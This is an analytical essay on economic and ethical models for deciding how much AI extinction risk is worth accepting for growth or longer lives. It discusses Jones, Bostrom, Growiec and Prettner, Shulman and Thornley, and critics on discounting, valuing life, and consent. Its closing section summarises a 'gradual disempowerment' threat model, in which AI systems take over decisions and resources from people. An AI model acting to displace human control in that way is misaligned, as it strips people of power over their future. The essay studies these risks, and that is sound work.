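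In the right-hand column, the cutoff works as Jones intends. Every estimate in the table is far below 29 percent, so the decision is the same whichever estimate is correct, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much weaker. LeCun and the median superforecaster would likewise both use the AI in all three columns, despite their different estimates. A cutoff can therefore show that some disagreements about δ do not need to be resolved before making a decision.

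Solving for the cutoff does not settle the decision in the middle column, because the cutoff there, 4.9 percent, falls inside the range of expert opinion. Other estimates are also near it. Growiec and Prettner cite a Metaculus forecast, as of March 2026, of 5 percent for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes, with AI contributing about 3 points, and figures of roughly 10 to 25 percent from the heads of leading AI companies. The calculation no longer requires a value for δ, but a planner choosing between yes and no still does, and has no track record to show which of these people to believe.

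Better forecasting would solve only part of the problem, because the answer also depends on γ, which forecasters cannot predict. A planner who trusts the AI experts' median of 3 percent gets one answer when γ is 2 and the opposite answer when γ is 3.

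## Ethical choices inside the welfare function

Forecasters cannot supply γ because it is only partly a fact about the world. Choosing it also means judging how much a gain to a rich person should count against a gain to a poor one. Most of the other parameters in a growth-versus-extinction model also depend partly on ethical judgments. The discount rate depends on how much later lives should count, and the population term on whether the world is better for having more people in it. An economist has to choose these values before the model yields a cutoff, so nobody can run it and stay neutral on the ethics.

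### How good life already is

The moral content of γ is clearest in the ceiling it puts on utility. In the reference case, the average American's utility is 6 out of a possible 7, so the model assumes that this person already has 86 percent of the utility that money could ever provide. The table shows this calculation for the three values of γ in Jones's working paper, next to his cutoffs for AI with 10 percent growth. It also shows the yearly consumption at which utility falls to zero, the model's value for being dead.

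| γ | Average American's utility as a share of the ceiling | Consumption at which life is no better than death | Cutoff risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 6% | $120 | 35% |
| 2 | 86% | $5,700 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 92% | $11,100 | 1.9% |

A planner who thinks people have barely begun to enjoy what wealth can offer will accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to get more of it, while one who thinks they already enjoy most of it will refuse a one-in-twenty chance. It is hard to imagine what evidence could show whether people enjoy 6 percent or 86 percent of the possible benefit. The same parameter, γ, also sets the planner's attitude to both risk and inequality, so the formula can't represent someone who is very cautious about gambles but not much bothered by inequality, or the reverse.

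Jones sets the value of death at zero and calls this a free normalization. The choice of zero is free, because only the gap between life and death affects the result, but the size of that gap is a judgment about when a life is worth living. Jones bases it on what Americans pay to avoid small risks, and the formula then extends it to everyone else. By his own figures, living standards in the poorest countries are about a fiftieth of the American level. At that level 7 − 1/c is −43, so the reference case assigns a life there a value far below that of death and treats the person's death as a gain.

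Nobody defends that conclusion. Jones himself, following the economist Sherwin Rosen, notes reasons why a year of life may not be worth less than a year's consumption. In the reference case, however, it is worth less for anyone who consumes under about $11,400 a year. The formula works for people near the American average but not for several billion others, who would also die in an extinction.

The model also sets the value of extinction at zero. Someone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the absence of future welfare could make that value negative. If extinction were as bad as a successful AI is good, with a value of −341.7 in the reference case, the cutoff would fall from 4.9 to 2.4 percent.

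### Whose life the planner values

Jones takes v, the value of a year of life, from the average American, but the planner's cutoff would be different for people who consume more or less. In the reference case, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5. Each dollar matters more to this person, so the amount to subtract from 350 doubles. Welfare is 350 − 50 = 300 without AI and 350 − 16.7 = 333.3 with it, so the cutoff is 10 percent. For someone who consumes twice the average, v is 13, welfare is 337.5 without AI and 345.8 with it, and the cutoff is 2.4 percent.

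If the danger is 5 percent, these two people disagree about whether to use the AI, and neither is mistaken. A planner responsible for equal numbers of both would add up their welfare and get a cutoff of 6.1 percent. That cutoff exposes the richer group to two and a half times the risk they would accept, and it stops the poorer group from using the AI at risks between 6.1 and 10 percent, which they would accept. Using the American average for all of humanity resolves the conflict in favor of caution, without anyone having argued for that choice.

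Prioritarian welfare functions give extra weight to the worst off. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that this favors launching sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But the planner has to decide who counts as badly off. If the worst off are those with the fewest years left, the old get extra weight and the best launch date moves earlier. If a life is complete at about seventy and further years add little, the young are worse off because they might not reach seventy, and the best date moves significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view, which he calls the "full cup". He points out that people dislike old age largely because of illness and loneliness, which a successful AI might cure.

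### Why valuing the future more can favor the gamble

A planner who lowers the discount rate gives more weight to future generations. One would expect such a planner to be more careful about extinction, and Jones finds that this is so only if AI leaves mortality alone. He considers an AI that brings infinite consumption at once, with γ at 2, and reduces the part of the discount rate that excludes mortality from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. (This part can be negative because it is net of births.)

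| | Cutoff at the original rate | Cutoff at the lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves mortality at 1% a year | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| AI halves mortality to 0.5% a year | 30.4% | 91.2% |

When mortality stays the same, the effective discount rate falls from 2 to 0.55 percent. Welfare with infinite consumption rises to 7/0.0055, or 1,273. Without AI, it is 1,273 minus 1/(0.0055 + 0.02), or 1,234. AI therefore adds only 39, while extinction would destroy a future worth more than 1,200. Ordinary growth would make people rich before long, so the advantage of being rich immediately cannot exceed 50, however patient the planner is. As the discount rate approaches zero, the value of the future grows without limit, so the cutoff also falls toward zero.

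When AI halves mortality, the effective discount rate on the AI path falls further, to 0.05 percent. Welfare on that path is 7/0.0005, or 14,000, against 1,234 without AI, and a planner would accept a 91.2 percent chance of extinction to get it. Welfare is so high because the model holds the birth rate constant, so halving mortality permanently raises population growth by half a percentage point a year. After 200 years there are 2.7 times as many people as there would have been, and after 1,000 years about 150 times as many. People that far in the future dominate the calculation when the planner discounts at 0.55 percent, though they would hardly matter at 2 percent.

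Jones tests whether the result depends on the constant birth rate by using a simpler world with no discounting, where the same number of people are born each year. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population with no further growth, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. He concludes that endless population growth is not essential to the result. The direction of the result does hold without it, but such growth accounts for much of the difference between 50 and 91 percent. Both cases also depend on the assumption that a world with twice as many equally happy people is twice as good.

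*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) varies that assumption too, using a parameter θ that runs from 1, where the planner adds up everyone's utility, to 0, where only average utility at each date matters. When θ is added to Jones's model and births are assumed to equal deaths without AI, the reversal disappears at θ = 0, where the patient planner's cutoff stays at 3.1 percent even if AI halves mortality. In the reference case, the cutoff with halved mortality falls from 29 percent at θ = 1 to 17 percent at θ = 0.5 and 4.9 percent at θ = 0. But the averaging view has a serious flaw of its own. It doesn't count longer lives as a benefit of AI, because a world where people live to 200 can have the same average utility at each date as one where they live to 100.

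Growiec and Prettner's main result concerns a different part of the discount rate. In their model, people face a yearly risk m of dying individually and a yearly risk M that humanity dies out. A purely selfish person discounts the future for both, since either would end that person's consumption. Someone who cares equally about descendants can discount less for m, because births make up for individual deaths. If the population is constant and people have no other source of impatience, only M remains, because births cannot make up for extinction. People who come to believe that M is higher should therefore become more impatient and invest less in anything whose benefits come late, including the prevention of extinction.

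Averting an extinction risk from AI adds less to humanity's expected future when the risk from other dangers is higher. If those dangers carry an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, humanity can expect to survive about another 100 years, and averting a one-time 10 percent risk from AI saves about 10 of those years on average. If they carry a risk of only 0.1 percent a year, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years, and averting the same AI risk saves about 100.

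The paradox is narrower than its name suggests, because Growiec and Prettner exempt measures that people believe will reduce M itself, and these include most proposals for dealing with AI. They also use the mechanism to explain why the world spends so little on prevention, but they observe that governments act as if M were close to zero. A government that ignores the risk cannot have become impatient because of it. The argument works better as a warning about what might happen once governments do believe in the danger, especially if they think AI is only one of several such dangers.

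### Existing people or everyone who might live

The largest ethical choice is whether to count people who do not yet exist. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of existing people, while an impersonal view also includes everyone who might be born later. Jones's planner takes the impersonal view but discounts future welfare. Bostrom's paper on timing takes the person-affecting view. In its simplest model, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 years if superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If δ is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as (1 − δ) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means δ must be below about 97 percent.

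Counting future people can reduce that cutoff almost to zero. Suppose Earth would keep its present population for another million years with or without AI, and AI would also give people alive today an extra 1,360 years. Those extra years are about 0.14 percent of a million, so the cutoff is about 0.14 percent. The million years is only an illustration, and the cutoff would be higher if AI protected humanity from other dangers. Even so, the same technology, with the same lifespans, goes from nearly always worth the risk to almost never worth it when future people are counted.

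Philosophers have long disagreed about why human extinction would be bad. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On "equivalence views", extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths along the way. Jan Narveson, who holds such a view, concludes that people have no duty to keep the species going if everyone freely chooses not to have children. On "further-loss views", the absence of future people is bad in itself, and Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Torres holds an equivalence view and is also skeptical that AI will kill everyone. An equivalence view does not by itself make anyone complacent about mass death, because it still counts the suffering and early deaths as bad.

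Bostrom's choice surprised people because he had done much to establish the impersonal case for reducing extinction risk. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the passage that limits the paper to existing people a "deniability clause". Haggstrom argues that Bostrom can reply that he was only following a premise, but that he is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leave the impersonal one for later. Commenters on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a related complaint. One wrote that the ethical framework "trivially overdetermines the answer" and that the rest of the paper was decoration. The point that a person-affecting perspective favors speed already appears in *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book.

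The framework pushes strongly toward launching, but the premise alone does not produce the 97 percent cutoff. That figure also requires enormous lifespans, no discounting and the assumption that a person's thousandth year is worth as much as the coming one. If AI adds only 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360, the cutoff falls to 33 percent. If people live the full 1,400 years but discount the future at 3 percent a year, it is 44 percent.

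Another objection is that, even if only existing people count, a count of their healthy years leaves out other things they want. Many of them want humanity to continue, or want their children to live in a world they recognize. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for relatives, but he thinks old people's wish to protect their grandchildren roughly cancels out young people's wish to save their grandparents. Haggstrom replies that this still covers only people alive today, while he cares about later generations.

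If each living person values humanity's survival as much as another 1,400 years of their own life, the cutoff in the simple model falls from 97 to 49 percent. To bring it down to 10 percent, people would have to value humanity's survival as much as 12,200 extra years. The objection is sound, but concern for humanity has to be very strong to outweigh such a large gain in lifespan, unless extra centuries are worth much less than the model assumes.

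Bostrom replied to his critics that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may deserve some influence in a "moral parliament", in which a person who is unsure about ethics gives weight to several theories. This approach is reasonable, but it means that the 97 percent figure reflects only one of those theories, and a policymaker would need to consider the others before acting on it.

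### Consumption as the measure of a good life

Jones told SIEPR that with 10 percent growth, "We're all going to be as rich as Bill Gates." Post-growth economists, who reject rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries, doubt this would do people much good. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that once people's needs are met, extra income does little for their wellbeing. They also expect AI developed in pursuit of endless growth to be more dangerous.

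Jones's model is partly consistent with the post-growth critique, at least when γ is 2 or 3, because both then imply caution about trading extinction risk for growth. If consumption above today's American average were worth nothing, no extinction risk would be acceptable for the sake of making average Americans richer.

People disagree about what makes a life good besides consumption. O'Neill and colleagues compared job satisfaction and exposure to automation in 417 occupations. By 2013 estimates, the jobs most exposed to automation were the less satisfying and meaningful ones. By 2023 estimates, that pattern had weakened or even reversed, because generative AI can now take over tasks in professions such as teaching and therapy. A utility function that contains only consumption leaves out the loss of work that people value.

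The reference case gives a rough sense of how much losing useful work could matter. AI with 10 percent growth adds 16.7 to welfare. A permanent loss of one third of a unit of utility a year, discounted at 2 percent, would cancel that gain. The yearly loss is 5.6 percent of what the average American's life is worth today, about as bad as losing a quarter of one's present consumption. If losing useful work hurts people that much, the cutoff is zero, and a planner should refuse the AI even if it is perfectly safe. Long-term unemployment may well be that bad for many people, though being out of work when everyone else has a job is different from living in a society where nobody needs to work.

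O'Neill and colleagues would replace maximizing with satisficing, which means meeting several needs at once, within environmental limits, without pushing any single goal to an extreme. The argument then no longer depends on the welfare function's ceiling or curvature, but someone still has to decide what counts as enough. Satisficing also gives no clear guidance on how much danger to accept on behalf of the billions of people whose essential needs, according to O'Neill and colleagues, remain unmet.

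### Whether behavior can settle the parameters

Modelers accused of hiding ethical judgments can fairly reply that a parameter makes visible a judgment that prose can leave unstated. An essayist who writes that we should take extinction seriously because we care about the future has also taken positions on discounting and population, without saying so. Few people would have guessed from a verbal argument that greater concern for the future could favor the gamble, but the formula lets readers trace this reversal at low discount rates to the population term.

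Defenders of these models can add that some of the parameters come from observation. The value of a year of life reflects what people pay for safety, and economists estimate discount rates and the curvature of the utility function from choices about money and health. If behavior determined the parameters, modelers would be reporting people's values instead of imposing their own.

Climate economists have already had this dispute. In his 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern discounted future welfare only for the chance of extinction, at 0.1 percent a year, because he thought that a person's date of birth should not affect how much that person counts. William Nordhaus used 1.5 percent, which he chose together with the curvature of utility to match actual returns on investments. Welfare a century away keeps about 90 percent of its weight at Stern's rate and 22 percent at Nordhaus's,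 and the two economists reached very different conclusions about how urgently to cut emissions. The philosopher John Broome sided with those who see the rate as an ethical question. People who have not been born do not trade in markets, so market returns cannot reflect their interests.

Behavioral evidence also conflicts. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future at an average of about 33 percent a year, while macroeconomic models typically use about 5 percent. Raising the effective discount rate from 5 to 33 percent in the reference case lowers the cutoff for AI that also halves mortality from 15 percent to 4.3 percent. The experimental results also vary with circumstances. People tend to be less patient about health than about money. They also tend to be more patient when surrounded by nature than by city streets, a difference that should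 have no bearing on how much extinction risk a planner accepts.

Curvature raises the same difficulty. For the value of extra years of life, Bostrom takes a γ of 0.26 from health economics, far below the 2 or 3 that Jones uses for consumption. This lowers the cutoff for a choice between 40 years and 1,400 only from 97 to 93 percent, while a γ of 0.9 would lower it to 30 percent. The health estimates come from people thinking about ordinary lifespans, not about living 1,400 years. A γ of 0.26 also implies that a typical person would accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death in order to double their remaining years. Bostrom observes that few people would take such a bet at 50 percent, and it seems doubtful that many more would at 40.

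Even on the question of who counts, both sides in the comments on Bostrom's paper appealed to behavior. His critics pointed to climate regulations that look decades ahead and nuclear waste policies that look centuries ahead. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on these policies than on people alive now, and leave large debts to later generations. Another commenter cited falling birth rates as a sign that people care little about posterity. These observations are all accurate, but governments both protect future people and leave them debts, so their behavior doesn't show which practice a planner should follow.

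## Whether human extinction can be priced

Economists also estimate the price of a death from how people trade money against small risks of dying. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two methods. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying this year by a small amount, often about 1 in 10,000. They can also look at what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms, or how much extra pay they want for servicing nuclear reactors or flying new planes. US agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million per expected death, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

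The risk of extinction differs from the risks in those studies. A 1 percent chance of extinction is a hundred times larger. The workers took their jobs voluntarily and received extra pay for the danger, and when one died, the rest of humanity survived.

### Early price tags

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, or roughly $94,000 for each of the about 6.4 billion people then alive. A hostile reviewer in Mises Daily presented the figure as an unintentional reductio ad absurdum of Posner's whole method. In a talk that Reason covered, Posner put the cost of a bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, made up of $7 million per life and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. That is more than his figure for the extinction of humanity, although the attack would kill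 only about a third of the US population.

Part of the explanation is probably Posner's view that people value their lives less as a risk grows more remote. As The Harvard Crimson summarized it, most people would want a huge sum to play Russian roulette, but at some point they stop paying for a slightly better seat belt. If so, a value of life derived from dangerous jobs is too high for something as unlikely as a giant asteroid. The philosopher Peter Singer called the argument "bizarre". Even if it is right, it has little bearing on AI, because a risk of 1 percent or more is not remote. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, agreed with Posner that such dangers deserve more attention but found his cost-benefit framework thinly developed and unevenly applied.

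The total also depends on whether future people are counted. A press article quoted by the blog Afflictor gives another of Posner's figures, $336 quadrillion, which includes Earth's future population. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports a calculation that values every present and future life at $50,000 and reaches $150 quintillion, 250,000 times Posner's $600 trillion. That valuation would justify spending $750 trillion a year on asteroid defense, nine times the output of the world economy. The economist Jason Matheny showed that the argument for more spending doesn't require such large numbers. He calculated that ordinary values of life would justify $16 billion to $32 billion a year even if humanity had only one generation left.

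### Jones's spending calculation

Jones is similarly cautious and counts only people already alive. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger will arrive sometime in the next 20 years, people could spread the cost over that time and pay about 5 percent of GDP a year. These figures assume the whole risk is removed, and how much to spend also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

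In Jones's model, a person divides this period's income between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. If humanity survives the period, the person goes on to a future worth V. The best amount to spend is where

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

The left side is the value of consuming a little more now. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much a little more spending lowers the extinction risk, and β discounts the future.

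Nobody has data on how spending affects the risk, so Jones guesses. In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything. Half of that risk would remain no matter how much was spent, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. A year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. With ten years until the danger arrives, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with other guesses, drawing the initial risk from between 0 and 2 percent and the removable share from between 0 and 100 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs, and zero in the 33 percent where the risk was tiny or money could do little about it.

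A shortcut in the paper shows how loose the guesses are. Jones multiplies the effectiveness of spending by the risk and by the value of a remaining life, which he puts at 180 years of consumption. He used 0.01 for effectiveness and 1 percent for the risk in the paper, then 0.1 and 0.1 percent in slides four months later. The product was still 1.8 percent because he had changed both guesses tenfold in opposite directions.

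Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year is also hard to reconcile with the value of life behind it. Over ten years, it adds up to about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which at $10 million per life is worth about $33,000. The discrepancy seems to arise because Jones multiplies the effect of spending by ten, for ten years of payments, but counts only one year's cost. If the cost also covers ten years, the best amount to spend is zero in the baseline and in most of the simulations. Spending 15.8 percent would be optimal if the starting risk were 10 percent, not 1 percent. At 5 percent, one of the median answers from AI researchers that Jones cites, the best amount would be about 8 percent of GDP a year.

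The later versions keep the original results, which Jones repeated in slides in August 2025. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Jones (2025) still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts that spending at more than $310 billion and gives the same 8 percent average. Jones told Gilson that he could not name the exact figure, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

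He may well be right. DT Next put the world's spending on the existential risks of AI at a little over $100 million. If 340 million American lives are valued at $10 million each, a $1 billion program pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million. The first billion dollars might easily do that, since researchers would start with the most promising work. But this depends on what safety research can achieve, which can't be inferred from the value of a statistical life.

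### What governments have actually paid

Jones supports his estimate with the comparison to Covid-19, but he doesn't put much weight on it. The pandemic was short, and he sees little reason to think that giving up 4 percent of GDP was the right response. Lashkari points out that Covid clearly killed individuals and that the costs of fighting it were well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative, as are the benefits of spending money to reduce it.

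Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, adds that people who stayed home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, whereas a country that reduces extinction risk also protects every other country. Chevalier suggests asteroid defense as a closer comparison. She estimates that the United States has spent $3 billion on it, a generous figure, and that this halved the risk of an impact that would destroy the country or much of it. Over ten years, that cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.0012 percentage points, which amounts to 4,080 fewer expected deaths nationwide. The cost is about $0.75 million per expected death avoided, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's approach implies.

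This is weaker evidence than it looks, because low spending reveals a low valuation only if the government turned down further protection at a reasonable price. A vaccine that saves lives for $100 each doesn't show that people value a life at $100. Chevalier assumes that more money would have bought safety at the same rate, but admits that it might not have. Better evidence is that Congress ordered NASA in 2005 to find most of the large asteroids near Earth, then left the work mostly unfunded for years. Even that may show only that nobody did the calculation. Stone (2005) had already warned in *Anti-Prognostication*, a review of Posner's book, that regulators often don't follow cost-benefit analysis. Chevalier also cites a 2023 survey in which 60 percent of Americans wanted asteroid defense to be a top priority for NASA.

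### A price in years of life

Bostrom's go/no-go model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* measures the loss in years of life instead of dollars. If people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it (a yearly risk of death of about 0.07 percent), a launch raises life expectancy at any extinction risk below 97 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 percent. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and notes that 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

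A commenter on the paper pointed to a footnote where Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The same arithmetic then applies to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42, and nearly 8 billion people die. The commenter thought almost everyone would find this horrifying. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to Bostrom's gamble, because the surviving 3 percent could have descendants. So if the certain killing is unacceptable, the gamble should be too.

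Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97 percent risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching AI raises life expectancy at any risk below that level, and it leaves out how the gains are distributed and whether later years are worth less. The paper's later models of when to launch include some of these factors. He also argued that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

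The first part of the reply is correct, so nobody should quote the 97 percent as a tolerable level of danger. The rest is less convincing. "Allowing technology to advance" may describe a government that declines to intervene, but it hardly describes a company that launches a system it expects to kill everyone. The point about inequality also oddly counts it in the gamble's favor that everyone might die together, since no survivors would be left better off than the dead. The commenter's comparison shows that life expectancy alone can't be the standard for such a decision, whatever number is used.

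### From small risks to large ones

Critics of these prices object that what people pay to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk is a poor guide to how they value avoiding a risk of 1 or 10 percent. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid the small risk cannot pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Wealth limits what a person can pay to avoid a risk, but they might demand any amount to accept one.

The reference case shows roughly how much this matters. In it, a person has utility 7 − 1/c and would otherwise keep consuming at today's level, where utility is 6. The table shows the share of lifetime consumption this person would give up to avoid a one-time risk of death, and the permanent rise in consumption they would want for accepting it. The second column extrapolates linearly from the value for small risks.

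| One-time risk of death | Straight-line estimate | Would pay to avoid it | Would want for accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 1 in 6 (Russian roulette) | 100% | 50% | no amount is enough |

For a 1 percent risk, the straight-line approximation is close enough that the objection barely changes Jones's $100,000, at least if people can pay over many years. The approximation is badly off at 10 percent, where this person would give up about three-eighths of their consumption to avoid the risk but would want triple their consumption to accept it. Above a risk of 1 in 7, no amount of wealth would be enough for them to accept it.

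Jones's cutoff model already uses this curve rather than the straight line, which partly answers the objection. But studies of small risks estimate only the value of a year of life at today's consumption. The rest of the curve comes from γ, and no study of bike helmets or wages can show whether people would refuse a 1 in 7 risk for any amount of money.

### A loss beyond the deaths

Chevalier observes that Jones has to assume that eliminating all human life is exactly as bad as losing each person separately. Lashkari raises the same question in his slides, and Jones concedes in his earlier paper that many people see a difference. Some philosophers think extinction is less bad than the separate deaths, and not bad in itself. But most people who raise the objection mean that extinction would also destroy everything people hope to pass on.

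Adding this extra loss to a model is easy, but nobody knows how large it should be. When Jones counts as many future people as are alive today, and values each of their lives at twice the average American's remaining years, his 15.8 percent rises to 29.5 percent. In the reference case, the cutoff falls from 4.9 to 0.4 percent if the end of humanity adds a loss ten times as bad as the loss of everyone's own future. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, cautions that if humanity's survival is worth vastly more than all the individuals in it, concern for individuals hardly matters by comparison.

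Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. They expect voters to reject such policies, so they leave future generations out of their main calculation.

Counting only the deaths, and not the end of humanity, doesn't undermine the argument in Jones's spending paper. If a safety program is worth its cost when only the deaths count, it is worth even more when the end of humanity counts too. But the omission does make the 4.9 percent cutoff for how much danger to accept too high.

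### Risk without consent

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump the gap in a bridge that is starting to lift. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver at least asked them. Häggström complains that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives his company may be risking.

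The taxi example doesn't isolate the role of consent, because an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also reject the jump. A 1 percent risk to four people at $10 million each costs $400,000, for a gain of five minutes. A better test is a passenger on the way to an emergency operation who would be more likely to live if the driver jumped. The driver should still ask first, which suggests Häggström is right that consent matters apart from the balance of costs and benefits.

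The value of a statistical life obscures the problem of consent, because much of the evidence for it comes from people who agreed to a risk in return for pay. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, draws on work on the ethics of risk in which consent is only one consideration. Imposing a risk is also harder to justify when someone other than the person at risk benefits, and hardest when the decision-maker does. Knutsson adds that the kind of benefit matters. Driving a little dangerously may be right to get an injured person to a hospital, but not to give somebody extra pleasure. For AI, this would make a cure for cancer a much better reason to take a risk than a larger income for people who are already rich.

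Häggström acknowledges that requiring everyone's consent goes too far, because no large project would ever happen if each of 8 billion people could veto it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson replies that anything less should not be called informed consent, because people cannot opt out. Häggström therefore settles for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He says no such election has taken place.

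An election would be much better than a decision by a few executives, but it would not fully solve the problem. Americans are only about 4 percent of the people extinction would kill, and voters on the losing side would still face a danger they had voted against. Waiting also affects people who never agreed to it, such as a patient who dies of a disease that AI might have cured. Häggström could answer that failing to provide a cure is different from exposing someone to a new danger. Many people share that view, but it has to be established by argument rather than by a vote.

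### The case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley think standard cost-benefit analysis supports far more spending to prevent catastrophes, even without a special price for extinction. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates to put an average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1 percent, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

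They then consider a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including better vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. They assume that the measures lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which saves at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Even if all the benefit comes after ten years and they discount it at 7 percent a year, it is still worth $646 billion, about $517 billion of which goes to Americans who are already alive. With less cautious assumptions, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

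Because the calculation counts only deaths, it avoids the dispute about whether extinction is a further loss. It also largely avoids the objection about consent, since the government is reducing a danger instead of imposing one. Its weak point is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley defend as plausible but do not derive. On their most cautious values, the measures are not worthwhile if the true reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points. On Jones's baseline guesses, reducing the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points would cost about $10 trillion, or a third of a year's US GDP, which is 25 times the cost in Shulman and Thornley. The two papers use nearly the same price of life, so almost all of the difference comes from how much they expect the money to reduce the risk.

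Most of the $400 billion is also for preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On the same cautious assumptions, that part pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. This is a good case for spending $10 billion, but not for spending hundreds of billions a year.

Not every economist wants to extend the method this far. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh argued that the usual tools suit small changes and risks that can be priced, because economies normally recover from the shocks economists study, whereas there is no recovery from extinction. Yet a finance ministry that agrees with Leigh still has to decide how much to spend on AI safety and how much on hospitals, and its budget will imply a price whether or not anyone calculates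 it. Chevalier's $0.75 million is a price that nobody chose. Writing the price down at least lets voters see and question why their government spends less to save a life from an asteroid than from a car crash.

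## Outcomes missing between extinction and prosperity

Jones's models allow only two outcomes, extinction and prosperity. Even if everyone agreed on how to value extinction, the models would still omit other bad outcomes, such as a small group seizing power with AI, a slow loss of human influence, a tyranny that nobody can overthrow, a disaster that most people survive, or a future with so much suffering that extinction would have been better.

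Jones's planner would count some of these futures as successes. In the model, a survivor's welfare depends only on consumption and length of life, so a world of rich people scores the same whether they govern themselves or have no political power.

### Rich but powerless

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. Firms need workers, whose wages also make them customers worth serving. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which has pushed them to build schools and extend political rights. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms and governments that keep people involved will lose out to those that don't, and the pressure to serve people will weaken.

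Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich, perhaps through shares or government payments, and GDP grows fast. But AI systems make more and more of the decisions, until almost all economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with people. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. Jones's model would count only absolute disempowerment as a loss, because people's consumption falls only in that case. If consumption grew at 10 percent a year under relative disempowerment, welfare in the reference case would be 341.7, the same as if AI had gone perfectly.

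Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as the main actor and people as bystanders. All the feedback in them makes matters worse, and society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition, yet people have often organized to redirect or resist an invention. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process, and answer that companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. That explains how resistance could fail, but doesn't show that it would. Jedlička's alternative also includes major social conflict, possibly set off by the mere expectation of very powerful AI. The objection, if accepted, is a reason to lower the probability of a quiet decline and add a violent struggle to the list of outcomes.

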